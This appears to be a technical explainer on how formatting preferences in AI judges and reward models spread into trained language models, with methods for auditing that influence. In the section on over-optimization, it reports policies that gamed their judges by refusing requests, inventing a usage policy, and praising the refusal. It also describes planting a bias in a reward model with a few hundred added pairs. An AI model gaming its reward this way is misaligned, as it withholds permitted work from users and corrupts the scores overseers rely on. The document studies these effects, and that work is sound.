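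The factor $p_0(1-p_0)$ is zero if the policy always or never uses the feature on that prompt. An overall starting rate of 10% can hide this. It may mean that a tenth of the answers to every prompt contain bold, or that all the answers to a tenth of the prompts do. In the second case the optimum changes nothing, because no prompt offers training a choice between bold and plain. (A real network shares its weights across prompts, so a habit learned on one can spread to others in ways that the formula ignores.)

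The terms $m_1$ and $m_0$ account for content, so bold can spread even when the policy inherits no taste for it from the judge. In an invented case, the judge gives no bonus for bold, and every plain answer scores 0. Of the bolded answers, 95% score −0.1 because their content is slightly worse, and 5% score +1 because it is excellent. The bolded answers are worse on average, and at β = 1 a starting rate of 10% hardly changes. At β = 0.2 it rises to 47%, because the exponential gives the few excellent answers far more weight. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, in which harder optimization reverses the direction of the drift.

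The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. With no KL penalty, as in many recent runs, the optimal policy would use any rewarded feature in every answer where it could. In practice, the run ends before that point, so how far the policy gets depends on the number of steps and the learning rate.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n, the judge's bonus has no scale to begin with, since all that matters is which answer comes first. If the judge always picks an answer that has the feature when there is one, the rate after selection is

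$$1-(1-p_0)^n.$$

If 10% of answers initially have the feature and n = 16, the chance that all sixteen lack it is $0.9^{16}$, about 19%, so selection raises the rate to about 81%. Any bonus, however small, has this effect if the answers are otherwise equal.

Answers usually differ in the quality of their content. Suppose their content scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and bold adds 0.41 points, as in the earlier example. Best-of-16 then raises the share of answers with bold from 10% to only about 18%, because the answer with the best content often wins without bold. Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression for the general case, where selection weights each answer by its rank among the policy's answers, raised to the power n − 1. A feature becomes more common if it is overrepresented near the top of the ranking, regardless of the reason.

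One round of selection can't make a rare feature common. If 0.37% of answers contain bold, the chance that a sample of sixteen includes at least one with bold is at most 5.8%. But a developer can train the policy on the winning answers and select again, and the second round starts from a higher rate of bold.

### Tiny score gaps in GRPO

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, even a tiny gap can count in full. Take a group of eight in which seven answers score the same and one bolded answer scores $b$ more. The mean is $b/8$ above the common score, and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{7}/8$. The advantage of the bolded answer is therefore

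$$\frac{b - b/8}{b\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65,$$

and $b$ has dropped out. A bonus of 0.001 points earns the same advantage as a bonus of 5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, derives the equivalent result with the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives 2.47. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantage does eventually shrink when the gap becomes comparable with that constant. In a group of two, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

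How often answers tie exactly depends on how the developer turns the judge's verdict into a score. A judge that gives whole-number grades will often give all eight answers a 7, in which case a slight preference for bold text has no effect. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, breaks such ties, as Liu and colleagues did.

Noise in the scores weakens the effect. If the bonus is 0.01 and each score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost all of the group's standard deviation comes from the error. The bolded answer's expected advantage falls from 2.65 to about 0.09, and the rest of its advantage in any one group is due to chance. Noise also makes the updates erratic, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that dividing by the standard deviation makes this worst on prompts whose answers have nearly equal scores. But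 over thousands of groups, the random errors tend to average out, while the bonus's effect remains because it always raises the bolded answer's score. Real differences in content shrink the bonus's share of the advantage in much the same way as noise does.

A developer can also skip the division. The bolded answer in the noiseless example would then get an advantage of 0.875 times the bonus, which is negligible for a bonus of 0.01. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when the scores are finely graded and noisy, and little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is an intermediate option. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, it gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the variance in scores,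 so near-ties count less than clear differences.

### How strongly judges prefer formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest experiment on formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They followed a preference from the labels into a reward model and then into several policies. The models are old, but few studies cover all of these steps.

Zhang and colleagues began by counting features such as bold text in existing preference data. In data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers they receive, 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones contained bold text. In comparisons from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that used GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 usually favors such features more than people do. But the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, and the answers GPT-4 preferred were a third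 longer than the ones it rejected, so this comparison can't separate GPT-4's preference for these features from the effects of those differences.

Their matched pairs are better evidence. They collected answers from seven open models, picked out those with a given feature, and removed it to make 200 pairs per feature. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which each judge chose the formatted version, with ties counting as half.

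| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 |

GPT-4's figure for lists is less certain than the others. In the detailed results, GPT-4 preferred the response with lists in 44.5% of pairs and had no preference in 53%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 71%, rather than 75.75%.

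FsfairX learned from a mixture of human and AI labels. Other researchers trained it further to remove several known biases, though not formatting bias, and produced OffsetBias. After this training, the preference for bold fell, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Formatting could also outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 chose a trigonometry solution with more rigorous notation over a plainer one with the same correct answer. After the researchers bolded parts of the plainer solution, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

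Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result and collected no human votes on these pairs. That baseline is too strict if readers like formatting, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose structured answers about as often as reward models did. Readers' tastes still don't easily explain the 98% figure for bold, since the two people in Soumik's test chose markdown only 57% of the time.

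### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

To see how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, the researchers started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and kept the 71,600 pairs with a clear gap in scores. For the baseline, they removed answers with the features they wanted to study. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting, and trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B.

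| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks bold | Picks list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

At 0.7%, the added data came to at most about 500 pairs, enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. About 100 pairs raised it above 70%. A reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs (0.7% bold and 1.4% lists) chose bold 83% of the time and lists 80%.

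So few pairs were probably enough because the answers in each pair differed only in format, which left format as the only feature the reward model could use to predict the label. The filtered data also contained no formatted answers that lost. Ordinary preference data is messier, so 500 biased pairs might have less effect there.

The 57.5% rate for bold without any added data may reflect a small preference in the base model, but it could also be largely chance, since a rate near 50% on 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

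### From the reward model into the policy

Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chat model. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. They then used DPO, with β = 0.1, to train the model on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Before DPO, the model already used bold text in 54% of its answers to AlpacaEval prompts and lists in 68%. DPO raised both rates with every reward model they tried. Bold text increased more with the reward model trained on additional data about bold text than with the baseline reward model.

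The baseline reward model also raised both rates, although it had no planted preference and the researchers had filtered formatted answers out of its training data. One possible reason is a leftover preference, such as the 57.5% for bold, which DPO at β = 0.1 can amplify considerably. Another is that the policy's formatted answers were better in other ways. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that formatting can still increase in the policy after formatted examples are removed from the reward model's data.

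Selection alone had a smaller effect. With the reward model that had learned both preferences, best-of-n raised the share of answers with bold from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%, as n grew. If every answer had a 42.8% chance of containing bold, whatever the prompt, a judge that always chose bold would have reached about 89% with only four draws. So either the reward model must often have picked the winner for its content, or the policy's answers to a given prompt must mostly have had similar formatting.

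To compare training methods, the researchers used an earlier version of Llama 3 8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold. All three runs used about 60,000 prompts and the reward model with both planted preferences. Offline DPO took all its pairs from the starting policy. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and collected new answers from the updated policy for each. PPO scored the policy's latest answers throughout training. The rates are from Zhang and colleagues, and the odds multipliers are calculated from those rates.

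| Policy | Bold | Odds multiplied by | Lists | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | – | 26.96% | – |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 12 | 44.8% | 2.2 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 79 | 46.9% | 2.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 99 | 55.6% | 3.4 |

If the rates come from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, 0.37% is only three answers, so the multipliers for bold are very rough. The gap between 4.2% and 26.9% is more reliable.

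Only 0.37% of answers contained bold at the start, so a set of five would include a bolded one less than 2% of the time. In offline DPO, at most about 1,100 of the 60,000 prompts could therefore teach the policy to prefer bold. Zhang and colleagues found that one round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on all 60,000. If bold had reached about 4% by then, roughly 19% of the prompts in the second round would have had at least one bolded answer, so the reward model would have had far more of them to favour in the later rounds.

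Iterative DPO had another advantage because the researchers reset the reference policy at each round, so the KL penalty kept the policy close to the previous round's version rather than the original. At the optimum, each round would multiply the odds by $e^{b/\beta}$ again, so three rounds at $\beta$ would have the same effect as one round at $\beta/3$.

PPO's result is harder to interpret because it started with a KL weight of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's. On lists it barely exceeded offline DPO, and it fell far short of its own optimum. A bonus of 0.25 points is enough to explain offline DPO's twelvefold rise in the odds of bold, and at PPO's starting weight the optimum for the same bonus would have bold in practically every answer.

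The comparison also lacks a run of iterative DPO or PPO with a reward model trained without planted pairs. The closest substitutes are two earlier policies from other teams, which started from the same model but used reward models trained on more preference data, none of it planted. The iterative DPO policy used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than the policy trained on the planted preference, and the PPO policy used it in 7.9%. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much bold text as a deliberate attack, so the planted pairs may not account for the whole rise in the researchers' runs.

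### When the judge's score stops tracking quality

Adding bold text is an easy way for a policy to raise its score, and under strong optimization pressure the policy can go on to exploit other weaknesses in its judge. In reward over-optimization, the training judge's scores keep rising while the quality they are meant to measure stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues showed this with small judges trained on grades from gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges graded answers without reasoning first, they gave the policies higher and higher scores throughout training, while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies eventually fell.

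With small judges that did reason first, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, because the trained models learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising the refusal. One of these models, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A second judge is therefore a weak check if the same trick can fool it.

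The same problem affects the quality figures for the formatted policies. After iterative DPO, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. These figures are corrected for length but not for formatting, and the judge was GPT-4, which favors bold text. On tests with checkable answers, the same policy improved from 76.9% to 80.5% and from 30.0% to 30.7% on two mathematics tests, and fell from 63.4% to 62.8% in programming. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may be real improvement in open-ended answers, which these tests don't measure, but measuring how much would require human readers or a judge unaffected by formatting.

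### Filtering the data or giving the reward model two heads

The simplest fix is to delete every training pair in which an answer contains the unwanted format. Zhang and colleagues tried this and lost 57% of their pairs, mainly because lists are common.

Their alternative gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality ($r_A$) and one for format ($r_D$). During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer won. An additional loss,

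$$|\rho(r_A, c)| - \rho(r_D, c),$$

uses the correlation ρ with a count $c$ of bold words or list items. Lowering this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with the count towards zero and the format head's correlation towards one. After training, the developer keeps the quality head and discards the other. (The published text names the format head as the one to keep, which must be a slip.)

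Bold text is rare in this data, and a batch without any gives no usable correlation. At first, this made training unstable and reduced the reward model's general accuracy. The researchers fixed most of the damage by grouping the pairs by whether they contain the format and skipping the extra loss where none do. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench after the researchers removed pairs where formatting might have determined the result.

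| Reward model | Picks bold | Picks list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Filtering | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads, grouped pairs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Both repairs removed nearly all the preference for formatting, but only the two-head version kept its general accuracy. The 50% target again assumes that readers are indifferent to formatting. The researchers then re-ranked existing chat models with a repaired reward model, and several Llama models fell while Claude and GPT-4 models rose. This tests the reward model as an evaluator, but doesn't show what a policy trained on it would write.

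*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares a newer repair with the two-head method and finds that both bring the win rates close to 50%, while filtering again lowers accuracy. It is probably not an independent replication, because its unrepaired reward model has the same win rates as the original experiment's, 89.0% and 92.5%. It also describes training data with planted pairs, 0.7% bold and 1.4% lists. If the original experiment used those pairs too, the reward model's strong preference for formatting did not come only from ordinary GPT-4 labels.

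### Formatting in newer reward models and policies

Later reward models still respond to formatting. *SteerRM* (2026) tested six of them with a method that finds internal features that respond to markdown and suppresses them while the reward model scores an answer. Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 percentage points on pairs where the wrong answer was formatted and the right one was plain. It fell by 5.1 points on average on pairs where the right answer had the better formatting, because formatting had been helping the reward models there. Better data may also help. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) identifies reward models trained on 26 million selected pairs as the most robust so far to length and formatting.

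Recent evidence about policies is scarcer. *RLAR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B policies trained on any of three existing reward models began to put every mathematical answer in a box. All three scored zero on one test because it required a different format, so those scores don't measure mathematical ability. A preference for boxes in the reward models is a plausible explanation for the policies' behavior, but it is not established, because nobody tested the reward models on boxed and unboxed versions of the same answer.

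Anyone measuring such a change should record how much formatting an answer contains as well as whether it has any, because the number of bold phrases can keep rising after nearly every answer has some bold text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the bold markers, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks in each answer.

Formatting can also increase when the reward doesn't depend on a judge's taste. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Training most strengthened the internal features for paragraph breaks, new lines and markdown. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of +0.93 with the reward. Training on one set of problems raised accuracy on another by 13 percentage points when answers had to follow the required format, but by only 3 points under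 more lenient marking, because the model had mainly learned to format its answers as the scoring required.

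## Telling the judge's influence from other sources of style

Formatting can spread through a policy's answers even when no judge favors it, as it did in the models trained on mathematics problems. If a policy uses many more bullet points than before and its judge prefers them, an auditor therefore has reason to suspect the judge but hasn't proved that it caused the change. Proof requires extra training runs that change only the judge or its preference. Weaker evidence takes much less work to gather and can show whether those runs are worth doing.

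### Where else a style can come from

A style that looks like the judge's doing may have come from one of five other sources, or from several together.

| Source | How the style gets in | The trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model has read a lot of text in that style | The style is there before any later training, and differs between base models that then receive the same training |
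| A teacher's answers | Supervised fine-tuning makes the policy imitate another model | The style rises during fine-tuning, and more so if the teacher wrote a larger share of the data |
| Human taste | The judge learned from people's votes, or happens to share their taste | The style rises with the judge's verdicts, but people choose it on matched pairs about as often as the judge does |
| The training algorithm | Updates strengthen some of the policy's habits whatever the reward | The style changes even when the rewards are random |
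| The system prompt | The developer's standing instructions ask for the style, or happen to set it off | The style changes as soon as the instructions do |

Human taste differs from the other four sources because the policy does inherit its style from the judge, but the judge is unbiased. Experiments on the policy can't show whether the judge is biased, so the auditor needs human votes on matched pairs.

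The system prompt is the easiest source to check because changing it requires no training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text noticeably raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. An auditor should therefore use the same system prompt for every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and repeat the count with at least one other prompt.

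Sources of style can also reinforce each other. Suppose a teacher's answers raise the share of the policy's answers with bullets from 5% to 30%, and a judge then multiplies the odds by four. The policy ends at 63%. Without the teacher, the same judge would have raised the share from 5% to 17%. No single way of dividing the 63% between teacher and judge is correct, but the auditor can still ask where this policy would have ended with the same teacher and an indifferent judge.

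### What a single training run can show

The weakest evidence that a judge influenced a model's style is that the style becomes more common during the stage where the developer uses the judge. An auditor can check this by counting the feature in answers from the checkpoints just before and just after that stage. Pretraining and fine-tuning can't fully explain a rise, because both were already over. But the rise could still come from something else in that stage, such as the algorithm or, in Olmo 3's data, the preference pairs that no judge had labelled.

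If a style keeps growing with more optimization (more training steps, a smaller β or a larger n in best-of-n), that is weak evidence of the judge's influence. Steady growth counts against a one-off cause, such as a new system prompt introduced at the start of the stage, but not against the training algorithm, whose effects also build up over time. Best-of-n rules out the algorithm because it involves no training. If bullets become more common as n grows, the judge's selection is responsible, though the judge may be selecting the answers for their content.

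A flat curve early in training does little to rule out the judge's influence. In Liu and colleagues' runs, some policies improved only slowly on gpt-oss-120b's scores until between steps 700 and 1,000, then improved rapidly once they had found an exploit, so an audit at step 500 would have missed it.

Matched pairs add direct evidence about the judge, but a bias found this way may be too small to explain the rise. Suppose the judge gives bullets an average bonus of 0.05 points and the developer trains with β = 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of bullets rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, which raises their rate from 30% to 41%. If the policy reached 70%, this bonus alone doesn't explain it, and the auditor should look for another cause or for a bonus that grew as the answers changed.

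The best evidence from a single training run comes from prompts that the judge never scored. Developers often use a judge to score conversation and a program to score mathematics. Suppose the share of responses with bullets rises from 30% to 60% on the judged prompts and from 20% to 25% on the others. The increase is 25 points larger on the judged prompts, and a cause that acts equally on all prompts can't explain that difference. The base model, teacher, system prompt and algorithm were the same for both groups.

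Comparing a model's style on prompts the judge scores with its style on other prompts can mislead in two ways. Conversation leaves more room for bullets than mathematics does, so the same cause may have a bigger effect there. A habit learned on judged prompts can also spread to the others, which makes the judge's influence look smaller than it is. A developer can fix the first problem by choosing at random which prompts the judge will score, but can't fix the second within a single run.

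### Why the comparison needs a run on random rewards

Shao and colleagues showed that a policy's style can change substantially even when the reward has nothing to do with its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and randomly gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

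Training on random rewards also changed how the model wrote. The share of its answers containing Python code, which it had no way to run, rose from 65% to 95.6%. An auditor who saw such a rise in an ordinary run, and knew that the judge liked code, would probably have blamed the judge.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can push a model towards habits it already has because GRPO, like PPO, clips its updates. Without clipping, one would expect the updates to cancel over time, since the random advantages average out to zero. With clipping, once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one exceeds a limit, usually written 1 + ε, raising the probability further no longer improves the objective. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, in three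 different ways, they saw no reliable rise in the model's use of code over 650 steps, though individual runs still improved or got worse by chance.

Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future research, but they present the clipping explanation more firmly in their revised abstract of February 2026. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal in itself. In their account, it makes the policy's outputs less varied, which may or may not improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that random rewards mostly failed outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers who attribute the gains to memorised test questions,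 or who find that random rewards can make a model worse.

An auditor can measure the total effect with a run on random rewards, without settling this argument about the mechanism. But if random rewards make a policy more predictable, a habit found in most of its answers should become more common, and one found in a minority should become rarer. The effect on bullets could therefore be positive, negative or zero, so an auditor can't use a figure measured on another model. Llama models, for instance, wrote no code in these tests before training, so they had no such habit to strengthen.

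The control run should differ from the real one only in its reward. It should be just as long, because random rewards changed the Qwen model's habits more slowly than the other rewards did. A convenient way to build it is to shuffle the judge's real scores within each group of answers. This keeps the spread of scores and the number of ties, and breaks only the link between score and answer. For DPO, a coin toss can decide which answer in each pair counts as chosen.

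### Swapping the judge

A judge swap keeps the starting policy, prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same, so if the final policies differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the difference must come from the judges.

The experiments of Liu and colleagues have this design, although they set out to compare kinds of judge rather than to study style. They started from three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) and trained each with GRPO under a range of judges built on Qwen3. All the judges had learned from labels by gpt-oss-120b. On a fixed set of answers, most of the judges below agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well. (The agreement figures use Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.)

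| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies end with high scores from gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

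The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, had the same base model and the same source of labels, and still produced very different policies. Agreement on a fixed set of answers evidently reveals little about where a judge will lead a policy. (The high scores came from the exploit, not from better answers.)

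Swapping one judge for another shows the effect of the judge as a whole, not of any single property. The judges in the table differ in size, reasoning and training, and two judges can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. At the same β, a judge with a wider spread moves the policy further from its starting point, and the policy may use more bullets for that reason alone. Comparing the two policies at an equal KL distance from the start, as well as after an equal number of steps, helps to detect this.

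Swapping judges doesn't reveal preferences that both judges share. If training on gpt-oss-120b's labels had made all of these judges prefer bullets, every run would have gained bullets, and comparing the runs would not have revealed that preference. It is therefore better to choose a second judge with a different base model and different training labels.

The effect of a judge also depends on the policy. The Llama policy did far better with the exploit on a public benchmark than the two Qwen policies, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the starting models. The result of swapping judges for one policy may therefore not predict the result for another.

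Cost is the main reason not to do all this routinely. One run of 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge took about five days on 64 graphics processors, half of them just to run the judge. (A control with coin-toss rewards would save that half.)

### Splitting a rise into parts

An auditor can use a random-reward control and a judge swap to separate the sources of a rise in a stylistic feature. In an invented example, a policy uses bullets in 30% of its answers before training, and the developer trains it three times from that same starting point.

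| Run | Answers with bullets | Added to the row above | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | – | – |
| Random rewards | 35% | 5 points | 1.26 |
| Judge B | 45% | 10 points | 1.52 |
| Judge A | 70% | 25 points | 2.85 |

The policy trained with judge A gained 40 points. Training itself accounts for 5 of them. The other 35 are judge A's effect, which is 25 points larger than judge B's effect of 10.

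The 10 points are the hardest to interpret. Judge B may favor bullets, perhaps because it learned from labels similar to A's, in which case A probably shares the preference. Or B may be indifferent to bullets but reward complete answers, which often have them. Matched pairs can help distinguish these cases. If B chooses the bulleted version in about half the pairs and gives both versions the same average score, it can reasonably represent an indifferent judge, and about 25 points of A's rise are inherited. If B favors bullets, a model trained on an indifferent judge's verdicts would have ended below 45%, so the inherited part is more than 25 points. If B penalizes bullets, the inherited part is less than 25 points. All of this assumes that A and B reward content in much the same way.

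The split also assumes that training itself has the same effect with real rewards as with random ones, which Shao and colleagues' results cast doubt on. When they rewarded correct answers, the share of answers with code rose sharply and then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language. With random rewards, the share kept climbing to 95.6%. Subtracting that rise from the change in the run with correct rewards would suggest that rewarding correct answers reduced the use of code, but it would be unclear how much of that reduction was real. The 5 points in the example therefore measure the effect of training when the reward carries no information, and that effect may be different in the other runs.

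The three parts can be measured in percentage points or in log-odds. A judge's bonus multiplies the odds, so it becomes a sum on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale makes little difference here, since the parts are 13%, 25% and 62% of the whole in log-odds, almost the same as in percentage points. Near 0% or 100%, the two scales can give very different shares, and the auditor should report both.

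Chance is a bigger worry. If the auditor checks 500 independent answers from each model for bullets, the gap between 30% and 35% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so it could be due to chance. More answers would shrink that margin, but to measure how much the result varies from one training run to the next, the developer has to repeat the runs with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the training data.

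### Editing only the judge's preference

The most convincing test changes only the judge's preference for one feature. Planting a formatting preference in a reward model does this. Policies trained with that reward model increased their use of bold and lists, but so did policies trained with a reward model without the planted pairs.

An auditor usually wants to go the other way and remove a preference. When a program can detect the feature, the simplest method is to correct the score:

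$$r'(y) = r(y) - b\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ has bullets}],$$

where $b$ is the average score gap on matched pairs. The corrected judge is indifferent to bullets on average and still assesses content as before. Suppose judge A, corrected in this way, produces a policy with bullets in 42% of its answers instead of 70%. The inherited part is then 28 points, by the definition of an inherited style. The swap's figure of 25 points was a little too low, which would make sense if judge B had a slight liking for bullets.

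A correction to the judge's reward should remove its preference for a style without penalizing that style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved when rewarded for putting its final answer in a box, but the gain disappeared when Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any answer containing the word "python". This is good evidence that the gain depended on code. But the edited reward penalized code instead of being neutral toward it, so a drop in code under such a reward would overstate how much of the policy's use of code came from the original reward.

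Retraining a reward model on new pairs to remove one preference may also shift others. Even the simple correction of removing the bonus for bullets has a side effect in GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores within each group. If bullets caused much of that spread, every other difference now counts for more, including differences in other stylistic features. The auditor should rerun the matched pairs for those features on the edited judge and count how often the features appear in the new policy's answers. One average correction also doesn't suit every answer, because a judge may reward bullets in a recipe but not in a poem.

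### When the judge is related to the teacher

Developers often use the same model, or close relatives, to write example answers and to judge them. The policy learns the model's style by imitating the examples, and the judge rates that style highly because it is familiar. Matched pairs would then show that the judge prefers the style, and the policy would have it, even if the judge's verdicts had contributed little to it.

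Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much this relationship distorts evaluations. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a student model on each set of answers. Students of different teachers then competed, with the teachers as judges. Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and $\bar W_i$ for the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score is

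$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, and the rival judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means the judges don't favour their own students on net.

For students based on Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 23.6%. In a symmetrical contest, that would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1%. Those two judges could still be biased, because the score compares them with each other, and any preference they share would cancel out, as it does in a judge swap.

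The researchers then varied how closely the judge and the teacher were related, using students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

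The 19.3% figure comes from a test of inheritance between models, in which a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the answers that trained a second Mistral model. The judge still favoured the second model, and the score was 22.3% when the second round used different prompts. An auditor therefore has to check how the model that wrote the training answers was itself trained. The 2.8% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the judges from different series were also older and probably less consistent, and random verdicts pull the score towards zero.

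Part of the leakage is clearly stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (these tests used a newer Gemini judge). Removing the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The three reductions add up to more than the original score, so they must overlap. Some of the drop may also come from the rewriting itself, which adds some of the rewriter's own style to every answer.

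One comparison tested students that imitated GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers against students trained through DPO on each model's verdicts on pairs of answers. The leakage score was 23.6% for imitation and 5.2% for DPO. This suggests that a policy picks up much more of a model's style by copying its answers than by learning from its choices. But this is only one experiment with a single round of DPO, and repeated rounds might well transfer more. It also measured how much the judges liked the students rather than how the students wrote. Still, if a developer used the same model as teacher and judge, the policy probably picked up more of that model's style from the teaching than from the judging.

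To separate the teacher's influence from the judge's, the developer can train four policies, one for each pairing of two teachers with two judges. Imitation is the main cause of bullets if their frequency depends mainly on the teacher, and the verdicts are the main cause if it depends mainly on the judge. If bullets become common only when the same model is both teacher and judge, neither cause is enough on its own.

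### Separating the base model from the fine-tuning data

The same crossed design can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call it cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They chose these two partly because the models' ordinary fine-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some tests, so there was a clear difference to trace.

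They studied cognitive biases rather than style, measuring 32 of them, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that contains the biasing element. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, and different seeds made only a small difference. The researchers found the same result in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had already fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

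Style may behave differently. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the students of different teachers had the same base model and prompts, yet a small classifier could identify a student's teacher from its answers 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. A few thousand examples may be enough to change how a model lays out an answer without changing how it responds to an anchor. But neither study both crossed base models with teachers and counted stylistic features, so we don't know how much pretraining contributes to style relative to the teacher. The design is more useful to an auditor than the result, because adding a second base model to a judge swap shows whether a style depends on the judge alone or, like the exploit in Liu and colleagues' runs, on a combination of judge and base model.

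### What an outsider can establish about a closed model

An outsider without access to a model's training can send the same prompts, with the same system prompt, to successive versions through the developer's API and count the bullet points in the answers. This shows whether the style changed between releases, but not at which stage of training. The outsider has no checkpoint from before the judge's verdicts, and the developer may have changed the base model, the teacher and the judge all at once. The developer may also add instructions that users can't see.

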